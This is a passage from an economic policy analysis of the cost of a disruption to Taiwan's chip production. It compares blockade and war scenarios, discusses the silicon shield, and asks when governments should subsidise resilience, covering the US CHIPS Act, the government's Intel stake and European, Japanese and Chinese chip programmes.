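| Bloomberg Economics | War between the United States and China | World GDP −9.6% ($10.6 trillion), China −11%, United States −6.6% |
| Bloomberg Economics | One-year blockade | World GDP −5.3%, China −8.9%, United States −3.2% |
| McKinsey | Loss of Taiwan's chips | Output −16% in China, −11% in the United States |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade, with no sanctions or military response | Over $2 trillion of activity a year at risk |
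| Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group | Full sanctions on China by the G7 countries | $3 trillion |

Most of Rhodium Group's total is $1.6 trillion in sales by companies that use Taiwanese chips. It also includes $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade and at least $270 billion of trade with China that would lack bank financing. These amounts are not directly comparable with GDP. If a phone company loses a $1,000 sale but no longer has to buy $700 of parts, its contribution to GDP falls by only $300. The parts makers may lose the other $700, but Rhodium Group leaves out such knock-on effects.

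Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade, a loss of 5.3% of world GDP, is a better guide to the cost of losing Taiwan's factories alone than its estimate for a war. Taiwan's chips disappear in both cases, but a war also ends trade between China and the United States, disrupts shipping, causes a bigger financial panic, and cuts off chips from other countries, including China's exports of mature chips. This additional damage raises the loss by 4.3 percentage points, or about $4.7 trillion. Even the blockade estimate includes some damage from new tariffs and financial panic.

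The losses are hard to divide more exactly because, for each industry, Bloomberg Economics counts only the larger of two losses, one from missing chips and one from lost trade. If an industry would lose 30% of its output for lack of chips and 40% for lack of export customers, it counts 40%. Restoring the industry's trade would then reduce its loss by only 10 percentage points. For the same reason, adding the $3 trillion for sanctions to the $10.6 trillion for war would count some losses twice.

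The size of the loss depends heavily on how chip users cope. Bloomberg Economics assumes that their output falls in line with chip supply, so a blockade cuts production of advanced electronics by 60% and of cars and home electronics by 30%. Industries that use chips directly account for about 5.3% of world output, which happens to equal the estimated loss from a blockade. Cuts of 30–60% would directly remove 1.6–3.2% of world output. The rest of the estimated loss comes from these industries' suppliers, new tariffs and financial markets.

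The estimate could be too high or too low because it assumes that output falls in line with chip supply. Companies could limit their losses by using scarce chips in their most valuable products, as carmakers did in 2021. But if a product needs a Taiwanese chip that nobody else makes, its output could fall to zero. Bloomberg Economics calculates that a war would cost over 15% of world GDP if all chip-dependent production stopped. McKinsey's estimate for the United States is more than three times Bloomberg's for a blockade, so McKinsey probably assumed much less substitution or much larger effects on other industries.

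Chip stockpiles matter mainly in a short crisis. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks, while McKinsey found that many of the largest American technology companies had enough for several months. Both could be right, because large companies can afford bigger stockpiles than their smaller competitors.

Both of Bloomberg's cases last a year, although it expects a real blockade to end much sooner. Assuming a full year overstates the cost by less than it seems, because fabs would take months to restart. If the fabs were destroyed, a first-year figure would clearly understate the total cost, because most of the lost capacity would still be missing in the second and third years.

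Financial losses would come first, with damage to factories following later. CSIS's *Scared Strait* concludes that the market reaction to a conflict, or even to the expectation of one, would do far more immediate damage than financial sanctions. Bloomberg Economics models the panic as a jump in expected share-price swings similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This may understate the panic, because share prices in 2026 depend heavily on AI companies that need Taiwan's chips.

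GDP is a poor measure of the effect on compute. Existing accelerators would keep working, but almost no new ones would arrive outside China once stocks ran out. If the world's compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, a year without new accelerators would leave it at 40% of the level it would have reached. AI companies would have to choose between serving customers and training new models.

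### How much fabs elsewhere could replace by 2030

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. Its second fab there should begin volume production of 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027. TrendForce cites a report that the site will eventually have ten fabs and two packaging plants. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, Wei said Arizona would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and more advanced processes once the site is complete. He has given no firm date for the latest $100 billion of the investment. TSMC also plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

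The share of the world's leading-edge supply that would survive the loss of Taiwan is

(1 − t) + t × a,

where t is TSMC's share of the market and a is the share of TSMC's leading-edge production outside Taiwan. Today t is about 0.9 and a is small, perhaps 0.05, so about 15% would survive. By 2030 Intel and Samsung may have reduced t somewhat, and a should be below the 30% that Wei expects for a finished Arizona site. If t is between 0.8 and 0.9 and a is between 0.15 and 0.25, between 24% and 40% of supply would survive. That would be a large improvement, but the world would still lose 60–76% of its leading-edge chips.

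Fabs outside Taiwan would already have buyers for most of their output. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, so these fabs will probably have little spare capacity. If they could make 10% more wafers in an emergency, they would replace only about 3–7% of what Taiwan had made. Governments could order the fabs to make accelerators instead of phone chips, but only customers with designs ready for those fabs would benefit quickly.

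Prospects are better for cars. In Bloomberg Economics' report, Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles at risk in 2026, but about 1 million in 2030 as the United States and Europe add capacity. However, Mickle cites a forecast by the industry association SEMI that American capacity will grow by 50% by 2030 but still account for only about 10% of the world's chip production, because other countries are building too.

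Packaging could limit the supply of accelerators even more than wafers do. If fabs outside Taiwan made 30% of the world's accelerator processors but packaging plants outside Taiwan could handle only 10%, the other 20% would be unusable unless they were packaged in Taiwan. Lapedus reports in *TSMC Posts Results, Invests $100B More In Arizona* that TSMC is building a packaging plant in Arizona. Intel offers a competing method, which Wei welcomed because it would relieve pressure on TSMC's lines. By 2030 some accelerators will probably be made entirely in the United States, but many American wafers may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

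TSMC's overseas fabs will also keep relying on Taiwan for new processes. Mickle reports an unofficial government rule that TSMC must introduce its most advanced technology on the island first. After TSMC announced its latest American investment in July 2026, Taiwan's government promised to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). If Taiwan were cut off, the Arizona fabs could keep making existing chips for a while, but the next process might be delayed by years. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* counts more than 300 companies in Taiwan's chip industry, covering design, masks, fabrication, packaging and testing.

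Fabs outside Taiwan would be most useful after an earthquake. A war could also stop shipments from Japan and South Korea, including high-bandwidth memory for American accelerators. Bloomberg Economics estimates that output of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75% in a war and 60% in a blockade.

### The silicon shield

Some Taiwanese officials hope that the island's importance to the chip industry will protect it, an idea known as the silicon shield. The argument is that the world needs Taiwan's chips and cannot soon replace them, and that an attack would stop their production. China would therefore hold back, either because it would suffer too much itself or because it expects other countries to defend Taiwan to save their own economies.

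The claims about chips are well supported, at least until 2030. Lin Chia-lung, Taiwan's foreign minister, relied on them in a November 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article to argue that the United States needs Taiwan if it is to lead in AI. The State Department's reply, as quoted in China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026), praised the trade relationship and welcomed TSMC's investment in America but did not promise to defend the island.

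Economic losses are less certain to deter China. In 2021 American officials warned chip executives that China might take Taiwan, but the executives doubted that Xi Jinping, China's leader, would damage his own economy by doing so. A few months later Russia invaded Ukraine despite the likely damage to its economy. Rhodium Group and the German Marshall Fund point out that Xi might consider inaction worse for himself, especially if he thought Taiwan was about to separate permanently. The prospect of heavy losses could still discourage him from attacking when nothing forces him to decide.

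The costs of war to China may also be falling. USIP's *Costly Conflict* cites an earlier Bloomberg estimate that war would reduce China's GDP by 16.7%, while Bloomberg's 2026 estimate is 11%. Changes in method may explain part of the difference. But the newer estimate assumes that China would keep its mature chips for its own factories, and it will have more of these chips as its industry grows. American restrictions also already limit China's access to TSMC's best chips, so it has less to lose than its size suggests.

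The expectation that others would defend Taiwan for its fabs is less reliable once China has imposed a blockade, because fighting could then double the economic damage to the United States and might destroy the fabs. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost the United States 3.2% of GDP and a war 6.6%. A threat to fight could still prevent a blockade, but only if Beijing believed it. The United States also has reasons to defend Taiwan besides chips, such as its alliances in Asia and the freedom of Taiwan's 23 million people.

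In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) argues that protecting TSMC's factories cannot justify an American war with a nuclear power. He fears that TSMC's investment in Arizona will pull the United States further into the conflict by giving it a larger economic interest in Taiwan. Others worry that the same investment will weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry, because the United States will have less reason to defend Taiwan's fabs once it has its own.

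The Arizona fabs could strengthen or weaken the United States' reason to defend Taiwan, depending on what they can do without the island. While they need Taiwanese packaging, engineers and new processes, they give the United States more to lose if Taiwan falls. Once they can operate without this support, that reason weakens. This is unlikely by 2030, but a Chinese leader willing to wait could expect Taiwan's chips to protect it less later.

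## Whether governments should intervene

If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, most of the losses would fall on people who neither own nor work for a chipmaker. The usual case for government intervention depends on four premises: disruptions harm people outside the firms concerned, firms therefore buy too little protection, governments can tell how much more is needed, and the remedy costs less than the harm it prevents. Even if the harm is real, a government can waste money by misjudging the risk or choosing an expensive remedy.

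### When a backup pays

A hypothetical firm relies on one supplier, which has a 5% chance of failing in any year. A failure costs society 1,000, of which the firm bears 100. A backup would cost the firm 20 a year and prevent 80% of the loss.

| | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a disruption | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average yearly loss at a 5% chance | 5 | 50 |
| Average yearly saving from the backup | 4 | 40 |
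| Yearly cost of the backup | 20 | 20 |
| Yearly chance above which the backup pays | 25% | 2.5% |

The firm will turn down the backup because it would pay 20 a year to save 4, even though society as a whole would save 40. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on others an externality. A subsidy of just over 16 a year would persuade the firm to buy the backup and leave society 20 a year better off.

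The subsidy helps only if the yearly chance of failure is between 2.5% and 25%. Below that range, the backup costs more than it saves. Above it, the firm would buy the backup anyway, so the subsidy would only transfer money to its shareholders.

Extra protection can cost more than the losses it prevents. Suppose the firm could prevent the whole loss by building its own factory, at a cost of 60 a year. Society would avoid losses of 50 a year, so the factory would leave it 10 a year worse off. The factory would cost 40 a year more than the backup and prevent another 10 in losses.

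### Who bears the harm

There is good evidence that supply disruptions harm more than the firms directly hit. After Japan's 2011 earthquake, even companies two steps along the supply chain from a firm in the disaster area lost sales. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* (*Washington University Law Review*, 2026) describes research by Christoph Boehm and colleagues, which found that the American affiliates of Japanese firms had almost no substitutes for the missing parts in the short run, and that their output fell nearly one for one with their imports.

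Sometimes buyers replace a supplier much faster. In 1997 a fire halted production of a brake valve that Toyota bought from a single source. Toyota recruited 36 other manufacturers, including a maker of sewing machines, and its Japanese plants were running again after five days. Calvó López and Golub, in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains*, argue that whole economies have more ways to substitute than individual companies do. A government that adds up what each company expects to lose may therefore overestimate the loss to society. But Toyota's solution would not work for most chips, because moving a design to another foundry takes a year or more.

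Harm to a firm's customers does not always require government intervention either, because the customers can pay for protection themselves. Suppose the other 900 in the example falls equally on ten customers. The backup is worth 3.6 a year to each of them, and slightly more than 1.6 from each would persuade the firm to buy it. But each customer would rather let the other nine pay, and a company further down the supply chain may not even know that it depends on the firm.

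*Uncertainty of Supply Chains* (2024) similarly argues that firms together do too little to reduce risks that affect many of them at once, because each firm gets only part of the benefit.

Companies do buy some protection. The network equipment maker Cisco could not keep up with $1 billion of new orders after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, so it invested in extra suppliers and better tracking. After the Japanese earthquake, it identified more than 300 affected suppliers and 7,000 parts within 12 hours. Indian firms whose suppliers face floods pay more to buy from several suppliers in drier areas. These cases show that companies respond to risks they know about, but not that they buy enough protection.

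*The Law and Economics of Resilience* concludes that most firms probably invest too little in resilience, but it acknowledges that direct evidence is scant and that it relies partly on research about other externalities. It predicts that the shortfall will be greatest where a product is a bottleneck, competition is weak and demand varies a lot. High-bandwidth memory, which has only three makers and goes through booms and busts, meets all three conditions.

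### Profits from a crisis

A firm that can still deliver in a crisis can raise its prices and win customers from its rivals. Suppose the disruption in the example also hits the firm's competitors, and the backup lets the firm earn an extra 350 while they are short of supplies. With a 5% chance of disruption each year, this is worth an average of 17.5 a year. The backup also saves the firm an average of 4 a year on its own losses, bringing the total gain to 21.5. This exceeds the backup's cost of 20, so the firm needs no subsidy.

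Price controls weaken this incentive. If the firm expects the government to limit crisis prices, halving its extra profit, the backup is worth only 12.75 a year and the firm won't buy it. Expected rescues have a similar effect. If the firm expects the government to cover half its losses, the backup saves it 2 a year instead of 4, and its total value falls to 19.5. A government can promise to do neither, but firms may doubt that it would keep its word once hospitals ran short.

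Governments can rescue companies without giving them cash. SNV's *Analysis of the EU Chips Act*, a German think tank's policy brief on the draft law, warned that two such measures, public chip reserves and joint purchasing, could discourage carmakers and other chip users from building up their own stocks.

Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, give another reason not to rely on crisis profits. In their model, a few suppliers choose their capacity before they know how much their customers will need. A supplier that builds plenty has to share the benefit with customers through lower prices, while one that builds too little can pass on its higher costs when demand is strong, because customers have few alternatives. The suppliers foresee this and build less than would be best for society, even if there are no rare disasters and everyone is indifferent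 to risk.

Crisis profits can therefore encourage a single firm to prepare, but they can also lead an industry as a whole to keep capacity tight. A firm has the strongest incentive to prepare when it expects its rivals to run out, and a weaker one when a few suppliers can all raise prices together. Toyota and General Motors made record profits in 2021, which shows how much of the cost of a shortage can fall on customers.

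Capponi and colleagues suggest subsidising capacity, increasing competition and encouraging customers to order in advance instead of buying on the spot market. Advance orders need little public money and, like memory contracts that commit the buyer to a quantity, reduce the supplier's risk.

### When diversification deserves a subsidy

Even if a government is right to intervene, it has to choose between encouraging second suppliers and encouraging domestic ones. Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023), in *Supply Chain Resilience*, study this choice with a model in which each firm makes a different consumer product from one specialised input. A firm can buy the input from a foreign supplier or from a domestic one, which is safer but more expensive, or the firm can pay to set up relationships with both. A disruption may hit one supplier or a whole country.

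The firm may buy less or more protection than is best for society. Consumers usually value a product at more than its price, and the firm ignores this extra value when it decides how much protection to buy, which leads it to buy too little. But some of the firm's profit in a crisis comes from customers its rivals would otherwise have served. That profit doesn't benefit society, so it can lead the firm to buy too much protection. Firms also charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too few of them even in normal times. Diversification partly corrects this by keeping more products on the market.

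The balance depends on how buyers respond to prices. In the simplest version of the model, buyers are equally willing to switch products at any price, and the first two effects cancel out exactly. In the more general version, buyers become more sensitive as a product's price rises, and firms' incentive to take business from rivals usually outweighs the consumer benefit that firms ignore.

| Buyers' sensitivity to price | Other conditions | Best policy |
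|---|---|---|
| Constant | Government subsidises purchases to offset high prices | Leave supply chains alone |
| Constant | No such subsidy | Subsidise diversification, without favouring home or foreign supply |
| Rises with price | No such subsidy, similar countries, total demand responds weakly to price | Tax diversification |
| Rises with price | No such subsidy, similar countries, total demand responds strongly to price | Subsidise diversification |
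| Rises with price | No such subsidy, foreign supply much cheaper but equally risky | Tilt towards home supply |
| Rises with price | No such subsidy, foreign supply riskier but equally cheap | Tilt towards foreign supply |

In the last row, the government should encourage some firms to buy abroad, even though the foreign supplier is risky. Firms already know about the risk, and most of them avoid it by buying at home. Suppose 70 firms buy only at home and 30 only abroad. If foreign supply fails, consumers can still choose from 70 products, but if home supply fails they have only 30, and the remaining firms can charge more. An extra product does more good when home supply fails, which is when firms that buy abroad can still produce.

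These results do not apply directly to chips. The products in the model go straight to consumers, so a missing one cannot stop another company's factory, as a missing chip can. The finding that firms may buy too much protection is therefore less convincing for chipmakers. The model also leaves out stockpiles and assumes that the risk of a disruption does not depend on how much a country imports. Its main lesson, that a supplier can be foreign and risky without giving governments a reason to subsidise a domestic one, still holds.

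Grossman, Helpman and Sabal's *Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains* extends the analysis to several stages of production. If governments cannot subsidise purchases of inputs directly, the best subsidies for resilience are often larger for early stages than for later ones. For chips, this could mean supporting a second producer of a chemical before supporting another fab.

### Learning and spillovers

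Governments also subsidise chipmaking in the hope of creating an industry that can later compete without help. This reason for subsidies would apply even if supply were never disrupted. It relies on chipmakers' costs falling with experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a rate of 20%, a chip that costs $100 after the first million units costs $80 after two million and $64 after four million.

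Fast learning alone does not justify a subsidy, because a firm that expects its costs to fall with experience has good reason to accept lower profits at first. The case for a subsidy is stronger if the firm's experience also reduces its rivals' costs. The firm earns nothing from this spillover, so it may produce too little. But if many of those rivals are abroad, the taxpayers who fund the subsidy also pay for cheaper production in other countries.

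Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured these effects for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. The learning rate averaged 20%. Firms learned three times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit of another firm's, and they learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. Experience with one generation clearly helped with the next in only two of the seven cases, and each generation lasted only three to five years, so any gains from a subsidy might be brief.

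Irwin and Klenow concluded that these spillovers gave no clear reason to favour domestic firms. They also could not tell how much of the learning was free. A company that gains knowledge through a joint venture or by hiring a rival's engineers may already have paid for it.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a paper first circulated in 2024, studied foundries instead of memory makers. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported what they paid for wafers. Ignoring a small constant, they estimate a foundry's experience with a technology as

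own output of that technology + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output of that technology.

A foundry's costs fall by about 22% each time its production experience doubles. It learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a foreign one, but there are many more foreign wafers. If a foundry has made 10,000 wafers and the rest of the world has made 100,000, the foreign wafers add as much to its experience as about 14,000 of its own would, which is more than its actual output adds.

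The size of these spillovers is uncertain. Goldberg and colleagues infer them largely from the low prices that newcomers such as China charged when they entered a market that Taiwan and Japan had opened. They cannot rule out that early subsidies explain those prices. Their estimated learning rate drops to 12% if they assume that foundries learn nothing from other countries. The October 2025 slides for *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg 2025) give a rate of 44%, with a range of 21% to 60%. The paper's latest abstract does not mention learning rates. There is better evidence that spillovers cross borders than there is for their size, because the older study of memory chips also found them.

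TSMC's pricing suggests a leading firm invests in learning without a subsidy. The 2026 paper estimates that Taiwanese foundries, mainly TSMC, give up about 8.6 percentage points of profit margin to gain experience. But this pricing also helps TSMC stay ahead and keeps production concentrated in Taiwan. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a government might subsidise another producer to reduce that concentration, even if firms keep all the benefits of their own learning.

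Their estimates give a rough idea of what splitting production would cost. If two foundries each make half of what one used to make, each learns from its own 50% of the output plus 0.14 times the other's 50%, or 57% of the original experience. Its unit costs are then about 22% higher, compared with 28% without spillovers. Spillovers weaken the case for subsidising a national champion, because foreigners share the benefit, but also make it cheaper to spread production across several countries.

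### Defence

Armed forces protect everyone in a country, including people who would refuse to pay for them. A chipmaker therefore cannot charge the public for keeping weapons factories supplied during a war, and its commercial customers have little reason to pay for it either. Bown and Wang (2024) think the rise of China's chip industry and the risks of concentrated production in East Asia raise issues beyond the usual ones of industrial policy. The US Defense Department was already worried about foreign chips in the mid-1980s (Irwin and Klenow 1996), and the federal government later provided matching funds for Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers.

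Grossman and colleagues recount that Wolfgang Mayer showed in 1977 that a country threatened with an embargo should subsidise domestic production if its industry would be slow and costly to adjust. In 1976, Jagdish Bhagwati and T. N. Srinivasan had studied the case where larger imports make a cut-off more likely. Each importer ignores its own small effect on that risk, so a tariff can be justified. Their reasoning also fits coercion, since every carmaker that buys its simple chips from China gives Beijing slightly more leverage over the others.

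Nobody can reliably price a wartime weapons shortage, but a government can calculate how much harm a subsidy would have to prevent to be worthwhile. Suppose a secure domestic fab costs $500 million a year more than buying abroad, and the chance of foreign supply being cut off is 1% a year. The fab is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $50 billion of harm in a cut-off. This seems plausible for a fab that keeps a country's air defences working, but not for one that makes chips for televisions.

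As a customer, a defence ministry can pay more for chips from a trusted fab or pay a manufacturer to keep an old production line open. These contracts meet a known need without subsidising the rest of the industry. A broader subsidy makes sense if the armed forces would need many more chips in a war than they buy in peacetime, or if they depend on civilian industries that would also run short of them.

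Governments have mostly supported the chip industry for reasons other than security. Goldberg and colleagues identified 58 policies supporting the industry between 2010 and 2022. Economic growth and development was a goal of 38, international competitiveness of 23, resilience of 10 and national security of only six. Many subsidies from those years should therefore be judged on whether they made the economy richer, and cannot be justified afterwards on defence grounds.

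### Poor information and lobbying

To set the right subsidy in the example, officials need to know the chance of a disruption, the loss to society, how much of that loss the backup would prevent, and whether the firm would have bought the backup anyway. A small mistake can change whether the backup is worth its cost. If the yearly chance is 2% instead of 5%, the backup saves society 16 but still costs 20, and nobody can reliably distinguish a 2% yearly chance of a blockade from a 5% one.

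Companies know more about their own costs and suppliers than officials do, but they have a reason to mislead the government. For example, a firm can claim to need a larger subsidy than it does. SNV doubted that governments had the expertise to interpret the detailed industry data that the draft EU law would let them collect.

Poor information matters less when protection is cheap. Suppose a stock of chips costs 5 a year and prevents the same 80% of the loss. The firm still won't buy it, since it would save only 4 a year. But society benefits if the yearly chance of the loss is above about 0.6%, so officials could overestimate the risk eightfold without wasting money.

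Lobbying tends to favour expensive remedies. A subsidy of $10 billion costs 100 million taxpayers $100 each, which is too little for most of them to campaign against. The few companies that would receive it can afford to spend heavily on lobbying for it. They also have a reason to describe ordinary commercial advantages as matters of national importance.

In 1983, for example, the Semiconductor Industry Association called DRAM the industry's "bellwether" and said it helped firms reduce the cost of virtually all their other chips. Irwin and Klenow later found that experience with one generation of DRAM usually did little to reduce costs even for the next. They did not test whether it helped with other kinds of chips. The more recent study of foundries did find some learning across technologies, but the association's claim was much stronger than the evidence for it.

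None of this shows that subsidies always fail. The Bush Center's *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy*, a sceptical commentary, accepts from Washington's chip policy that government can sometimes help an industry grow, but says that this costs much more than most people realise. Officials therefore cannot judge a subsidy by the industry's growth alone. They also have to ask how much of that growth would have happened without it.

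### Subsidy races

Governments can spend a lot competing for the same fab without adding to the world's supply. Suppose a company has decided to build one fab and slightly prefers country A. Country B offers it $2 billion, and A matches the offer. The fab goes to A, as it would have without either offer, but A's taxpayers have paid the company $2 billion.

If each government pays for an additional fab instead, production becomes less concentrated, but there may be too much capacity. *Building Resilient Supply Chains*, by Bean and Kuehn, describes fears of a glut in mature chips, partly because of Chinese subsidies. Past gluts caused large losses and left companies with less money for research. Another glut could bankrupt some of the producers that governments hope to use as alternatives.

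A subsidy race could also have benefits. If a little experience reduces costs a lot, and some of that experience spreads abroad, subsidies in several countries could lower prices worldwide and create competition for the leading firm. Goldberg and colleagues call this a possible "race to the top", but had not yet simulated it in their 2026 paper. However, Goldberg suggested in her slides that spillovers might lead governments to subsidize too much. It is not yet known which effect is larger.

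Allies can coordinate their subsidies to avoid bidding against one another. Coordination can also help when governments would otherwise spend too little. If the loss of 1,000 in the example fell equally on three countries, the backup would save each about 13 a year. None would pay the full 20 alone, although together they would save 40. Like the firm's ten customers, each government may wait for the others to pay.

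## Subsidies, state shareholdings and tariffs

Since the chip shortage of 2020–2023, governments have competed hard for fabs. They can pay part of the building cost, buy shares in the company that builds, or tax chips made elsewhere. Each measure affects a company's choice of location differently. A fab can take years to produce its first chips after it is announced.

### How each measure affects where a company builds

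Suppose a company can build a fab abroad for $20 billion or in the United States for $24 billion, and the American fab also costs $200 million a year more to run. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the American fab costs $6 billion more.

| American measure | Benefit to the company of building in the US | Cheaper location |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Abroad, by $6 billion |
| $3 billion grant | $3 billion | Abroad, by $3 billion |
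| Tax credit for 25% of the building cost | $6 billion | Neither |
| Tax credit for 35% of the building cost | $8.4 billion | United States, by $2.4 billion |
| 25% duty, with $3 billion of chips a year sold to the US | $7.5 billion | United States, by $1.5 billion |
| 25% duty, with $1 billion of chips a year sold to the US | $2.5 billion | Abroad, by $3.5 billion |

The last two rows assume that the company bears the duty itself. If its customers have no other supplier, it can add the duty to its prices and stay abroad. A duty on chips also doesn't apply to chips inside imported phones and servers unless it covers those products. Extending the duty to chipmaking machines makes the American fab more expensive to build. A 20% duty on $15 billion of imported machines would add $3 billion.

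A duty also works only if the company expects it to last. If the company sees an even chance that the next president will repeal the duty before the fab opens, the expected benefit in the fifth row falls from $7.5 billion to $3.75 billion, and the company does better by building abroad. A grant paid during construction does not carry this risk.

Buying shares in a company does not by itself make it cheaper for the company to build in the government's country. If a government pays $5 billion for shares worth $5 billion, the company gets cash, but its existing owners give up an equally valuable claim on future profits. The purchase affects where the company builds only if the company could not raise the money elsewhere, the government overpays, or the government attaches conditions about location.

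### The US CHIPS Act

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in July 2022. It provided $39 billion for factories, mostly as grants, and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of building and equipping a chip factory. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35% but kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026.

By January 2025 the government had signed contracts for more than $30 billion in grants, including $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung. It pays the grants in stages as companies reach agreed milestones. The tax credit has no overall limit and may cost far more than the grants. If $100 billion of TSMC's American investment qualified at 35%, the credit would be worth $35 billion, more than five times the company's grant.

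Some of the fabs are now producing. TSMC makes 4 nm chips in Arizona, Intel has started its newest process there, and Texas Instruments opened a fab for mature chips in Sherman, Texas, in December 2025. It is harder to tell how many of these fabs would not have been built without the Act. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all announced their main projects before Congress passed it, but they already expected subsidies, and Intel said the size and speed of its Ohio project would depend on them.

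Other projects have been delayed or have failed. Intel planned to open its Ohio fab in 2025 and now expects to open it in 2030 or 2031. Samsung slowed work on its fab in Taylor, Texas, for lack of customers until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025. Wolfspeed, which makes power chips, filed for bankruptcy in 2025 before receiving the $750 million the government had offered it. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm has scrapped two flash-memory plants in New York, worth about $45 billion, in a dispute over American export licences.

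These setbacks had different causes, and larger grants would not have solved all of them. Samsung needed orders, and a fab without customers loses money even if it is built at half price. Paying the grants in stages limited taxpayers' losses on stalled projects.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's subsidies into a shareholding. Intel had already received $2.2 billion under the CHIPS Act. The government received 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company, in exchange for the remaining $5.7 billion and another $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure military chips. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its foundry business.

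The stake gives taxpayers a share in Intel's gains and losses, which a grant would not have done. Its value rises or falls by about $4.3 billion for every $10 change in Intel's share price. Intel's other shareholders gave up part of the company in return for money that the government had mostly promised already.

The deal probably did less for American chip production. It added almost no money to what Intel had already been awarded, although it delivered the money sooner. It also released Intel from most of the conditions attached to its grants, which weakened the government's ability to insist that Intel finish the Ohio fab. The government's right to buy more shares discourages Intel from selling its foundry business, which matters because no other American company is trying to make leading-edge logic chips for outside customers. However, that right does not ensure that the foundry gets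 orders.

Owning part of Intel also gives the government a conflict of interest. Its shares would rise in value if it imposed tariffs on chips from TSMC and Samsung or pressed Nvidia or Apple to move orders to Intel. Because officials who want a second source of advanced chips might favour such measures anyway, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether they are protecting the country's supply or the government's investment.

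### Europe, Japan and China

The European Union's 2023 Chips Act aimed to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The €43 billion usually quoted as its funding combines EU, national and private money. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found that the European Commission controlled only €4.5 billion, about 5% of the total funding the Commission expected the Act to mobilise. The Commission forecast that Europe's share would reach just 11.7% by 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022.

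National governments pay most of the subsidies. Germany is providing €5 billion for a fab in Dresden that TSMC owns with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The partners plan to start production in 2027, using older processes suited to cars and industrial machines. Germany had also offered Intel €9.9 billion for two advanced fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel ran into financial trouble and cancelled them in July 2025, before construction began. As a result, Europe lost most of its planned leading-edge capacity.

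A planned revision of the Act, often called Chips Act 2.0, is a chance for the EU to replace the 20% target. Market share is a poor measure of security, because Europe could raise its share by making more of the chips it already exports and still depend on Taiwan for accelerators and on Asian plants for packaging.

Japan has subsidised both an established foreign chipmaker and a new domestic one. It promised about ¥1.2 trillion towards two TSMC fabs in Kumamoto. The first has made mature chips since the end of 2024, and its minority owners include Sony and the car-parts maker Denso, which need such chips. Japan has also committed more than ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to mass-produce 2 nm chips in Hokkaido by 2027. When Rapidus was founded, Japan's most advanced logic factories were several generations behind the leading edge. The company showed working 2 nm transistors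 in 2025, but a prototype does not prove that it can achieve high yields or win customers from TSMC.

The first Kumamoto fab was a safer use of public money than Rapidus, because TSMC already knew the process and customers had invested in the fab. Rapidus would give Japan a leading-edge manufacturer of its own if it succeeds, which TSMC's fabs do not. But taxpayers will bear most of the loss if it fails, because private companies initially contributed only ¥7.3 billion.

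China's central government has raised over 680 billion yuan, roughly $95 billion, through three national chip funds launched in 2014, 2019 and 2024. The funds buy shares in chip companies, and local governments add their own investments, cheap land and loans. The funds' total is not directly comparable with American grants, because a fund may recover its money or make a profit by selling its shares later.

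This spending has helped China expand its chip production. China leads the world in capacity for mature chips, and CXMT and Chinese toolmakers are gaining market share. SMIC makes fairly advanced chips without EUV machines, though at higher cost. Foreign export restrictions also pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers, so the national funds account for only part of these gains. Some projects were expensive failures. Hongxin, a foundry in Wuhan with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan, collapsed without making a chip. In 2022, investigators detained several managers of the national funds on suspicion of corruption.

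Pledges, fabs under construction and working fabs are easy to confuse in lists of government achievements. The table separates them for some of the largest projects outside China.

| Project | Announced | Construction | Chips shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $265 billion, 12 facilities | Several fabs under way | Yes, from the first fab |
| Intel, Ohio | $28 billion, two fabs | Under way but delayed | No |
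| Intel, Magdeburg | €30 billion, two fabs | Cancelled before it began | No |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | Over $20 billion, two fabs | Second fab under way | Yes, from the first fab |
| TSMC and partners, Dresden | Over €10 billion, one fab | Under way | No |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | About ¥5 trillion | Pilot line built | Prototypes only |

### American chip tariffs, step by step

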